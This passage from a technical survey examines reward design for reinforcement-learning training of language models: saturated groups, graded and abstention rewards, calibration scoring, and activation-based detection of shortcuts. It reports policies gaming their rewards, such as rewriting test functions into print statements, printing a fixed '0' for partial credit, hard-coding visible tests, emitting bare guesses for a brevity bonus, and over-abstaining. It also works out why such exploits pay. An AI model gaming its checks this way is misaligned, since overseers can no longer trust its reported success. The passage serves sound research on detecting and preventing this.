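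The second run's collapse probably wasn't reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it, because the combined reward for correctness and brevity fell along with accuracy. A correct answer could earn at most 1.3, so the collapsed policy averaged at most 0.596 × 1.3 ≈ 0.77 on these problems. At step 400, the same run had solved 87.8% of them and so averaged at least 0.878. A likely reason for the drop in reward is that GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so its updates don't always raise the average reward.

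Li and colleagues produced a clear case of reward hacking by adding a second reward. Training Qwen3-4B for correctness alone raised the share of hard mathematics problems it solved within four attempts from 7.6% to 63.4%. With an equally weighted reward for answers under 200 tokens, the share reached only 22.0%, and the model wrote nine-token answers that contained only a guess. Reducing the brevity reward to a tenth of the total weight still gave only 21.3%. Similarly, when Qwen3-1.7B could earn a second reward for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, 98.4% of its programs exited almost immediately and it solved none of the test problems.

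Correctness was far from saturated in these runs, since the original model rarely solved a problem. Many groups therefore had no correct answers, and the weight on brevity cancels in those groups just as it does when every answer is correct. Li and colleagues fixed most of the damage by rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct. The policy then solved 58.1% of the problems, and its answers were 44% shorter than those produced after training for correctness alone.

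Restricting the bonus to correct answers may not be enough once correctness saturates, because every answer in an all-correct group qualifies, as does any wrong answer the grader accepts. Lee and colleagues also rewarded brevity only when the answer was correct, and one of their two runs still collapsed. Their bonus kept growing as answers got shorter, whereas the other experiment gave the same bonus to any correct answer under 200 tokens. A bonus that stops growing is probably safer, since it gives the model no reason to keep shortening its answers.

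Format rewards can do similar damage, as the planted-bias experiments showed, although those experiments didn't isolate saturated groups either.

The evidence that other influences cause reward hacking is weaker. All prompts share the same model parameters, so updates from unsolved prompts can change behavior on solved ones. The Arctic-SWE experiment shows that this can make a policy forget solved tasks, but not that it leads to reward hacking. GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference copy also still applies when all outputs in a group earn the same reward, and it pulls the policy back toward that copy.

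*TRCA* (2026), a method for training agents, sets advantages to exactly zero in groups with uniform rewards as a precaution against amplifying numerical noise, but the paper doesn't report that such noise caused hacking. Random differences in a judge's scores could also produce full-sized advantages, but they would push the policy in inconsistent directions. A consistent preference in the judge, such as one for longer answers, would be more dangerous because it would keep pushing the policy in the same direction.

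### Learning from saturated prompts

The simplest response is to discard groups whose outputs all earn the same reward. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops these groups after sampling and draws new prompts to fill the batch. A later method, GRESO, uses earlier rewards to predict which prompts will produce such groups and skips them before sampling. DAPO's approach requires much more sampling as the pass rate nears 1. At a pass rate of 0.99, only about one in 13 groups of eight outputs contains a failure.

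*APR* (2026) notes that DAPO's filter also keeps a length reward from dominating in all-correct groups. This works only if the filter uses correctness alone, because total rewards in such a group vary with length. Dropping a group neither reinforces nor corrects errors that the grader accepted.

Published comparisons make it hard to judge how much these filters help. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* found that the number of prompts per step and the learning rate can change which selection method appears better, and its authors knew of no earlier comparison that had varied these settings.

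Kim and colleagues instead made saturated problems harder, in January 2026, by starting the model partway through one of its own mistakes:

1. They sampled 128 answers to each of 7,500 mathematics questions and selected the 2,147 questions with between one and seven wrong answers.
2. For each question, they took one wrong answer and cut it off at nine different points, from 10% to 90% of its length.
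3. They kept the partial answer from which the model went on to succeed closest to half the time.
4. They trained the model to continue from that partial answer and still reach the correct result.

If a model solves a problem 95% of the time, eight ordinary attempts contain 0.4 failures on average. Starting the model partway through a wrong answer, at a point from which it succeeds half the time, raises that average to four. Training this way raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%, compared with 40.7% after ordinary training on the same questions. Training on an equal number of new questions of medium difficulty gave 44.0%. A version that needs less compute, which always starts the model from the first half of the wrong answer, gave 44.3%.

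The trained model recovered better from misleading early steps, but it departed somewhat more often from correct ones. The method relies on failures the grader recognizes, so it can't target errors the grader accepts. It also left out 2,455 questions on which all 128 answers passed.

In September 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, compared several responses on about 4,300 mathematics problems. They chose problems on which all eight of the original model's answers were correct. These are average scores on eight benchmarks:

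| Change to training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 28.15 | 35.76 |
| ordinary GRPO | 28.93 | 38.74 |
| two of eight answers deliberately wrong | 31.53 | 41.22 |
| added score from a reward model | 29.62 | 40.24 |
| added judge's score for reasoning | 30.01 | 38.23 |
| added judge's score for diversity | 27.97 | 35.11 |
| more random sampling | 29.74 | 38.05 |
| irrelevant text in the problem | 28.05 | 39.26 |
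| rephrased problem | 27.41 | 37.35 |
| two zero rewards added to each group | 29.15 | 32.90 |
| three zero rewards added to each group | 30.70 | 35.87 |

Ordinary GRPO still helped, probably because eight correct answers don't prove that a model will always solve a problem. A model with a 95% pass rate on a problem gets all eight answers right 66% of the time, and can still fail on it later.

Yang, Wang and colleagues got the best results by telling the policy to write incorrect solutions, which added 2.60 and 2.48 points over ordinary GRPO on the two models. Replacing only the final answer of a correct solution with a wrong one did worse than ordinary GRPO on both models (27.70 and 33.38), perhaps because it penalized sound reasoning. Writing whole wrong solutions also helped when only 40% of the training problems were saturated. But each method has only one score per model, so some of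 the smaller differences may be noise.

The poor result for diversity is the closest these experiments come to showing that a second reward does harm in saturated groups. When every answer is correct, the added score has full influence, whatever its weight. Training with it left the 4-billion-parameter model slightly worse than no training. The paper doesn't show whether the policy learned to exploit the diversity judge.

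Adding two rewards of zero to a group of eight passing outputs reinforces all eight equally, including any wrong answers the grader accepted. The mean of the ten rewards is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each real output gets an advantage of +0.5, whereas ordinary GRPO would have given it zero. Replacing two of the eight outputs with deliberately wrong answers has the same side effect. If the other six pass, each gets an advantage of +0.58, whether or not it is correct. The experiment used mathematics problems with known final answers, which probably produced few accepted errors, so its gains may not carry over to code tasks with loose tests.

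*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes another method, RL-ZVP, which uses the policy's uncertainty about each token to create advantages in uniform groups. This also restores an update without adding information about which passing outputs are correct.

When there are several rewards, training can shift toward the ones that still have room to improve. Wang, Chen and colleagues proposed such a rule in August 2026. It normalizes each reward separately and then multiplies its weight by a factor that shrinks as the reward approaches its maximum:

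$$\tilde w_k = w_k(1-s_k)^\gamma$$

Here s_k is the average reward for objective k, rescaled from 0 to 1, and γ controls how quickly the weight shrinks. With equal starting weights and γ = 1, a format reward averaging 0.95 gets a weight of 0.05, while a correctness reward averaging 0.4 gets 0.6.

They compared this rule with GDPO, which also normalizes rewards separately but keeps their weights fixed. The new rule gave higher accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons, though it produced more answers over the length limit in 10. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that GRPO had reduced to 33.2%, the new rule gave 49.9% and GDPO gave 42.6%.

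The rule assumes that a high average reward means the policy has mastered an objective. If loose tests pass 99% of programs and the brevity reward averages 0.5, the rule gives brevity 50 times the weight of correctness, even if many of the passing programs are wrong. Wei and colleagues reduce this risk by setting a minimum weight for correctness. They also set each problem's target length to the average length of its correct answers, so the policy loses reward for answers that are too short as well as too long.

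### Errors among the best answers

Restoring a signal helps only if the grader can tell which of the passing outputs are better. *Chasing the Tail* gives a theoretical reason why mistakes among the best outputs matter most. It starts with the policy that best balances reward against a penalty for drifting from the starting model π₀:

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

A smaller β means a weaker penalty. The exponential gives much more weight to outputs with high rewards. Suppose the starting model's outputs are spread evenly over qualities from 0 to 1, and the grader scores each one correctly. With β = 0.1, 63% of the trained policy's outputs have quality above 0.9, and less than 0.01% have quality below 0.1.

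Now suppose the grader gives the same spread of scores but puts some outputs in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of an output that scores u, the trained policy's average quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

With β = 0.01, different grading errors have very different effects:

| Grader | Average quality after training |
|---|---|
| ranks everything correctly | 0.99 |
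| reverses the bottom half | 0.99 |
| reverses the top tenth | 0.91 |
| reverses the top half | 0.51 |
| gives the whole top half full marks and ranks the rest correctly | 0.75 |

(The last row comes from the first formula because the second assumes no ties.) The starting model's average is 0.5, so reversing the ranking of the top half of outputs cancels almost all the benefit of training. In this model, saturation alone does less damage. Ties at the top still let the policy reach the top half, but they provide no signal for improving further.

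Developers should therefore refine rubrics by comparing excellent answers with each other. In the method *Chasing the Tail* proposes, stronger models first write a pool of answers to a prompt. After these are scored with the current rubric, a language model compares the top two, identifies what distinguishes them and adds or revises criteria accordingly. The process repeats with the new rubric. In one medical example, two strong answers tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer met.

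The experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and later compared the trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The middle columns show results on health questions, and the last two show how often each rubric preferred the same answer as GPT-4.1 on a sample of training prompts:

| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench | Agreement on strong answers | Agreement on weak answers |
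|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | 21.7% | 0.300 | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| refined with one good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| refined with one excellent pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| refined with four excellent pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| refined with four excellent, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 47.9% | 69.8% |

Refining the rubric by comparing excellent answers mainly improved its agreement with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong answers, as the theory recommends. But even the best rubric agreed on fewer than half of those pairs, partly because ties counted as disagreements. In longer runs, policies trained with the original rubric, or with one refined using a single pair, peaked early and then declined rapidly. Rubrics refined using several varied pairs delayed this decline but didn't prevent it.

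The win rates may overstate the improvement because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. Using the same model for both was a deliberate choice to keep differences in preference from affecting the comparison, but it means the win rates measure how well the rubrics captured GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores on HealthBench, a more independent check, also improved.

The most common refinement required answers to state something explicitly (16.7% of changes), while only 6.6% of changes introduced penalties. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubrics that mostly list things to include can produce longer and less accurate answers. Refinement could worsen this problem unless it also adds criteria that penalize errors and padding.

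### Tasks that counted as solved after training stopped

Saturation can also hide a decline from the people monitoring a run. In the main Arctic-SWE run, Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 7,500 coding tasks and retired each task once all eight attempts in a group passed. The remaining tasks were harder on average, so the mean reward on them would have fallen even if the policy had been improving. To correct for this, the recorded reward counted every retired task as solved:

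$$\tilde r = \frac{m + (D-m)\,\bar r}{D}$$

D is the total number of tasks, m is the number retired and r̄ is the mean reward on the rest. This correction hid most of the policy's decline on SWE-bench Verified:

| | Step 250 | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks retired | 35.3% | 48.0% |
| Mean reward on remaining tasks | 0.437 | 0.258 |
| Recorded reward | 0.636 | 0.614 |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 64.2% | 55.6% |

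The held-out score fell 13.4% from its earlier value, while the recorded reward fell only 3.4%. At step 450, retired tasks contributed 0.480 of the recorded reward of 0.614, and nobody had checked during training whether the policy could still solve them.

Some of those tasks could have retired by luck before the policy mastered them, since a task with a true pass rate of 0.9 has a 43% chance of passing all eight attempts each time it comes up. To test this, Liu and colleagues ran 900 tasks that had retired by step 350 four more times each. The average reward was about 0.95, so most of the tasks had been close to mastered. By step 500, the average on the same tasks had fallen to about 0.85. Since the policy was no longer training on them, updates from other tasks must have caused the drop.

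Part of the decline came from attempts that ended early because of invalid formatting or excessive length, which earned a reward of −1. On one of the three task sources, such attempts rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200, enough to explain up to 0.04 of the 0.10 drop. The rest of the drop suggests that the policy had lost the ability to solve some tasks, and there is no sign that it had learned to exploit the tests.

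A larger model, with 9 billion parameters, trained on the same pool and retired nearly as many tasks, but its performance on them barely fell. Its average reward on those tasks was about 0.97 at step 350 and 0.96 at step 500. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacked the capacity to retain old skills while learning harder tasks, and they suggest bringing retired tasks back into training. By step 500, the smaller model failed at least one of four attempts on roughly 30% of its retired tasks, so many of them could have provided a useful training signal again.

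## Experiments that gave the grader more levels

Cole's proof about a third grade doesn't show whether finer grades produce a better policy. The direct test is to train the same policy twice on the same criteria and change only the judge's scale.

### True/false verdicts and ratings from 0 to 10

Zhang and colleagues ran this test with rubrics. The judge marked each criterion true or false in one arm and rated it from 0 to 10 in the other. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B on medical and scientific questions, with either the small Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as the judge. This made eight combinations of policy, judge and field. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the trained policies on two test sets per field, which gives 16 comparisons.

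With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of answer pairs tied early in training, and in 3% to 8% of groups every answer got the same verdict. Using ratings instead reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and the share of uniform groups in seven. The policy trained on ratings had a higher average test score than the one trained on verdicts in 10 of the 16 comparisons, including seven of the eight with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge.

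The table gives the gain from ratings in percentage points. The number in parentheses is the standard deviation to expect for the difference between two single runs, calculated from the reported spread of each arm:

| Policy and training judge | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, small judge | −0.1 (0.9) | −1.1 (1.5) | +2.9 (7.4) | +3.1 (1.9) |
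| Qwen2.5-1.5B, strong judge | +0.6 (1.4) | +0.5 (0.8) | +1.9 (2.8) | +1.5 (0.8) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, small judge | −0.8 (0.9) | +0.2 (0.9) | −0.3 (1.4) | −1.1 (0.5) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, strong judge | +0.8 (0.5) | +0.5 (0.6) | +3.2 (1.6) | −0.2 (1.3) |

Eleven of the 16 differences are smaller than this spread. Only two are more than twice as large, and they have opposite signs (+3.2 and −1.1). Averages over repeated runs vary less than single runs, so a few of the other gains may be real. But if ratings made no difference, they would still score higher in at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons about 23% of the time, and these comparisons aren't independent, because the same trained policies are tested on both test sets in a field. The average gain was 1.1 points with the strong judge and 0.4 with the small one, which is weak evidence for a small benefit when the judge is capable. In a repeat with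 a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better on three of four tests, but that comparison used only the best score each run reached.

Ratings can add information about quality because they let a judge give partial credit for a compound criterion, but it's less clear that these judges used the extra levels well. The small judge's accuracy, measured against three stronger models, rose in three of four settings, but it also gave more credit where the criterion wasn't met. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate in all four of its settings, although its ratings seemed to help training most. Accuracy isn't quite comparable between ratings and true/false verdicts, because a rating that is one point off counts as 90% right, while a verdict is either right or wrong. None of the measures shows whether ratings rank previously tied answers correctly.

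Zhang and colleagues suggest that ratings helped by breaking ties, but other results in the same study make this doubtful. When the small judge gave its true/false verdict before its explanation instead of after, the tie rate rose in all four settings, and yet all eight test scores improved, by 1.8 points on average. In another case, GPT-OSS-20B judged Qwen3-1.7B's medical answers without writing any explanation. The tie rate doubled from 35% to 69% and the uniform share went from 6% to 39%, but both test scores stayed within 0.2 points of their earlier values. (The tie rates come from the first 80 steps of one run.)

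Extra ties did coincide with worse results when the small judge marked a whole rubric in one call. For Qwen3-1.7B on science, the tie rate rose from 26% to 64%, and the two test scores fell by 1.1 and 2.2 points. But marking everything at once also made the judge more lenient, so the ties may not have caused the drop.

The experiment measured performance, not reward hacking. The final grader also used rubrics, so padding an answer to collect credit could raise its score without making it better, as happened in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues.

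### Separating "I don't know" from a wrong answer

For factual questions, an extra reward level can separate a wrong answer from "I don't know". Right/wrong scoring gives both 0, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is then never the best choice. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while abstaining scores 0. If a wrong answer scores −1 instead, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so abstaining is better. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for abstaining.

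If an error costs λ points, an answer with probability p of being right earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This beats abstaining when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

Answering is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, and above 90% when it is 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution to match.

The same change affects a GRPO update. Suppose a model answers a hard question eight times and gives one right answer, one "I don't know" and six wrong answers. Under right/wrong scoring, the right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38, so training discourages abstaining exactly as much as answering wrongly. With rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, the advantages are +2.33, +0.90 and −0.54. Under this scoring, abstaining gets a positive advantage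 whenever a group has more wrong answers than right ones.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared these two kinds of reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and tested it on CRAG and three other question sets. The model could read retrieved documents, and a language model checked its answers. These are the average results:

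| Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| right/wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| three-level reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Right/wrong training nearly eliminated abstention. Compared with that training, the three-level reward led to 7.8 fewer right answers and 28.9 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. Wei and colleagues summarize results by subtracting the wrong share from the right share. That difference equals the average three-level reward, so it naturally favors their method. The separate right and wrong shares are more informative, and most people would probably accept that loss of right answers to avoid so many wrong ones.

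The extra level for abstentions adds new information. The grader can easily recognize an abstention, and developers care about the difference between abstaining and answering wrongly. The extra level doesn't help separate a right answer from a wrong one that the grader accepts.

### Abstaining too much

A policy can overuse the new level. Wei and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining and kept +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers. On CRAG, the results followed the confidence that each reward makes worthwhile:

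| Reward for "I don't know" | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 reduced errors by 3.6 per 100 questions but also reduced right answers by 6.1. Wei and colleagues call this excessive abstention. The policy did roughly what it was rewarded for, so this isn't really an exploit. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that the size of this reward controls the tradeoff between accuracy and wrong answers, and that moderate values work best, particularly for larger models.

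The failure was more serious when Wei and colleagues replaced the language model checker with simple rules. The policy abstained on about 96% of CRAG questions, got 3.6% wrong and answered essentially none correctly. The likely cause is that simple rules reject right answers with unexpected wording. If a checker rejects half of all right answers, an answer with an 80% chance of being right passes only 40% of the time and scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average. Abstaining, which scores 0, is then better even when the model's answer would probably be right. Under right/wrong scoring, the same checker mistakes would have slowed learning but would not have made abstaining the best choice.

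*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) kept two reward levels but scored abstaining the same as a right answer instead of a wrong one. Its reward is 1 for a right answer or an open expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of questions from PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure facts. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. So a two-level grader can reduce wrong answers if it groups abstentions with right answers. A policy that maximized this reward would never risk an answer, because abstaining always earns full marks, but the trained model still answered about 45% of the PopQA questions.

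*KARL* (2026) describes runs with a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for abstentions and −1 for wrong answers, in which abstention took over early and training could not reverse it. In those runs, most of the groups that provided a training signal about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. If six answers are wrong and two are abstentions, GRPO gives the abstentions an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong answers −0.58. These advantages would be the same if abstaining earned −0.99 instead of 0, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Lowering the reward for abstaining therefore doesn't help in these groups. Once every output is an abstention, all the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops.

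### How hard questions silence easy ones

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain why a policy might stop answering questions it can answer. Let a be the probability that the policy answers a question, v the log-odds of that probability and v₀ their starting value. If answering earns m on average, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, then training pushes v at the rate

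$$\dot v = a(1-a)\,\big[m - \beta(v - v_0)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the reward, and the second is the drift penalty, which is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model. Both are multiplied by a(1 − a), which approaches zero as answers become rare, so the penalty weakens along with the reward.

If each question had its own v, this would do little harm, because questions with positive m would still move toward answering. But a language model uses the same parameters for all questions. When answering everything would lose points on average, training on the hard questions lowers the model's shared tendency to answer, so it becomes less likely to answer the easy ones too. The average reward still rises from a negative value toward zero, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

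Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Their training method subtracts a group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's normalization can't explain the result. On 500 easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control, they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

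Che and colleagues built these mixtures so that answering every question would lose points. They think the TruthRL policies escaped because retrieved documents or selected questions can make answering worthwhile on average. The untrained Llama model's results on CRAG fit that explanation: with documents, it got 48.8% of questions right and 43.5% wrong.

GRPO can also erase the size of a penalty. Suppose seven of eight outputs abstain and one answers. If the answer earns r and the others earn 0, the mean is r/8 and the standard deviation is |r|√7/8, so the answer's advantage is

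$$\frac{r - r/8}{|r|\sqrt{7}/8} = \pm\sqrt{7} \approx \pm 2.65$$

A wrong answer gets −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. A penalty of 9 is meant to make the policy answer only when it is more than 90% confident, but in groups like this the policy learns to answer above 50%. TruthRL would not show this problem because its penalty of 1 already corresponds to 50%. With larger penalties, an added level can distinguish outputs in the reward but lose its intended value before it reaches the policy.

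### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a policy can always answer and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to do this with the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 10% confidence, the reward for a wrong answer is only −0.01.

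If an answer is right with probability p, the average reward is highest when q = p, and it then equals

$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

This grows with p, so the policy does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and reporting its true probability of being correct. Both terms are necessary. With the Brier term alone, an honest policy's average reward is −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of zero when the answer is certain to be wrong. A policy could then earn a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues warn about this exploit in earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone.

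Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard confidence score, brings the exploit back even with the correctness term in place. If the model has probability p of being right, an honest answer then earns p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) on average, which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so it scores higher than an honest answer in that range.

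With the Brier score, accuracy barely changed and stated confidence became much more reliable. The calibration error in this table is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| | Right/wrong reward | With Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA, calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| six other datasets, accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| six other datasets, calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |

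Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to create uncertainty. After right/wrong training, the right answer in a random pair of one right and one wrong answer had the higher confidence 50% of the time, no better than chance. With the Brier score, this rose to 69%, though the model still sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

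The new reward has many levels, but the grader still marks each answer only right or wrong. The extra levels come from scoring a second output, the policy's stated confidence. That output is useful to readers, but this method can't expose wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the grader reliably passes a certain wrong answer, the policy gets the highest reward by giving that answer with full confidence.

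Che and colleagues prove that the correctness term should also have more weight than the Brier term. With equal weights, the average reward is p², where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. The slope is 2p, so the reward barely increases when the model improves on questions it nearly always gets wrong. They doubled the weight on correctness and made the model answer every question during training, then applied a confidence threshold afterward to decide which answers to give. The share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80% on the mixture that had caused the collapse, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result doesn't show that written confidence would work as well.

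### Scoring the internal signs of a shortcut

Finer scores can also come from inside the policy. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used such scores to separate honest programs from hacks that earned the same reward. They trained two small models on programming problems and let them edit the function that ran the tests. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 more for passing every test, so a correct solution and a rewritten test function could both earn 3.5. Phi-4-mini first rewrote the tests, but its own programs still failed them. It then tried to solve the problems, and after about 25 steps it returned to the tests and replaced them with print statements. On easier problems, where honest solutions earned reward more often, it never returned to rewriting the tests.

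To detect hacking, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations. In one pair, a support worker either closes tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in the model's internal activations between the two kinds of sentence to get a direction, then projected an output's activations onto it to get a shortcut score. This score contained new information, since a randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen honest attempt 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for directions for verbosity, formality or code style.

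The method standardizes the scores within each group, so that z is the number of standard deviations above the group's average. It then lowers the reward r before GRPO calculates advantages, in one of two ways:

$$r' = r - \alpha\max(z, 0) \qquad\text{or}\qquad r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,s(z)\big)\ \text{ if } z > 0$$

Here α sets the strength, and s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{−z}) rises from 0.5 at z = 0 toward 1. (Wu and Tang describe reading the activations at the prompt's last token. Taken literally, this would give every output in a group the same score, so the reading presumably includes the output.)

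The penalty is one-sided because a two-sided one would reward outputs for scoring below average. With α = 2, subtracting 2z from every output's reward would add 4 points for an output two standard deviations below average. A program with that score that only compiled would earn 4.5, more than an honest solution with an average score. The policy could then gain more by suppressing the internal signal than by solving problems. With a one-sided penalty, lowering a score further below average earns nothing, though lowering a hack's score to the average still removes its penalty.

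These are the results with α = 2. Wu and Tang measured hacking with the test function editable and solved problems with it locked:

| Training | Phi-4-mini, hacks | Phi-4-mini, solved | Llama-3.2-3B, hacks | Llama-3.2-3B, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| subtracted penalty | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| multiplied penalty | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
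| penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| tests locked during training | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Of these results, Gupta and Joshi's survey describes the one for Phi-4-mini with the multiplied penalty. The formula suggests that the penalty's fine gradation was not the reason it worked. At α = 2, the multiplier drops from 1 to just below 0 as soon as z rises above zero, so an output barely above average loses its whole reward. This is close to a yes/no flag with a threshold at the group average. The subtracted penalty is gradual, since a hack with z = 1 still earns 1.5, and it did much worse. Lowering α to 1 in the multiplied version lets hacks keep up to half their reward, and Phi-4-mini's hack rate at that setting was 84.0%.

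A threshold at the average should also take reward from honest programs, because some outputs in any varied group score above average. Yet when Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini with the tests locked, it solved 15.0% of problems with the multiplied penalty and 15.2% without it. A more worrying weakness is that the score is relative, so if all eight outputs hack with the same shortcut score, z is zero for each and they all keep the full 3.5 points.

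## Partial credit that was gamed, and rewards kept coarse or bounded on purpose

Adding levels to a reward can make training worse if the policy can reach a new level, and earn more reward, without getting closer to solving the task.

### Credit for programs that run

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostics*, used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on programming contest problems in Lua, a language with little training data. Their standard reward was 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. In two more runs, they also gave 0.2 to any program that finished without an error but printed a wrong answer:

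| Training reward | Held-out contest problems | LiveCodeBench in Lua |
|---|---|---|
| pass/fail | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| with partial credit, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| with partial credit, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

The policies trained with partial credit often ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0", sometimes labeled a "draft" answer. When the researchers instead gave partial credit for passing only the tests shown in the prompt, policies learned to hard-code the answers to those tests. The researchers kept the pass/fail reward.

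The drop on the held-out contest problems is large, but the drop on LiveCodeBench is less certain because two other pass/fail runs with the same main settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%. All of these policies still beat the untrained model's 11.0%.

A short calculation shows why printing "0" was attractive. It earns 0.2 every time. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability p, crashes or times out with probability c, and otherwise prints a wrong answer. It earns p + 0.2(1 − p − c) on average, which exceeds 0.2 only if

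$$p > \frac{c}{4}$$

If 40% of honest attempts crash, more than 10% have to pass for honest attempts to earn more reward on average than printing "0". A small model may not reach that pass rate on hard problems in an unfamiliar language.

GRPO also makes the 0.2 matter more than its size suggests. If no program in a group passes, and half print "0" while the other half crash, the programs that print "0" get an advantage of +1, the same as if they had solved the problem.

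Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, use a reward that pays far more for failed attempts. It gives a weight of 0.6 to how well the program works and 0.4 to security, which earns full marks if an automatic scanner finds no risky code. These are the totals for programs with a clean scan:

| What the program does | Functional score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| has a syntax error | 0 | 0.40 |
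| has valid syntax but crashes | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| runs but prints nothing | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| prints something but passes no tests | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| passes half the tests | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| passes every test | 1.0 | 1.00 |

An empty file earns 0.64, and a single line that prints "0" earns 0.76. Replacing a syntax error with that line adds 0.36, more than the 0.24 added by going from that line to a full solution. If we ignore programs that pass only some of the tests, the same calculation as before shows that an honest attempt with valid syntax earns more on average than printing "0" only if it passes more often than it crashes.

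Sijwali and Saha rewarded these early steps because a pass/fail reward treats wrong output and no output the same as a syntax error. In their benchmark of existing models, about 60% of failures were wrong output and 25% were no output at all. Their trained model wrote valid syntax for 60% of prompts, up from 45%, and passed at least one test on one prompt out of 20. But two other training runs lowered the share with valid syntax to 15% and 25%, and Sijwali and Saha didn't compare their reward with a pass/fail reward.

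This pilot doesn't show that the policy learned to print meaningless output, but the published figures wouldn't reveal it if it had. If 60% of programs have valid syntax, the staged reward should average at least 0.47. The reported average is 0.41, so the evaluation probably used a different functional score.

### Progress credit from a separate model

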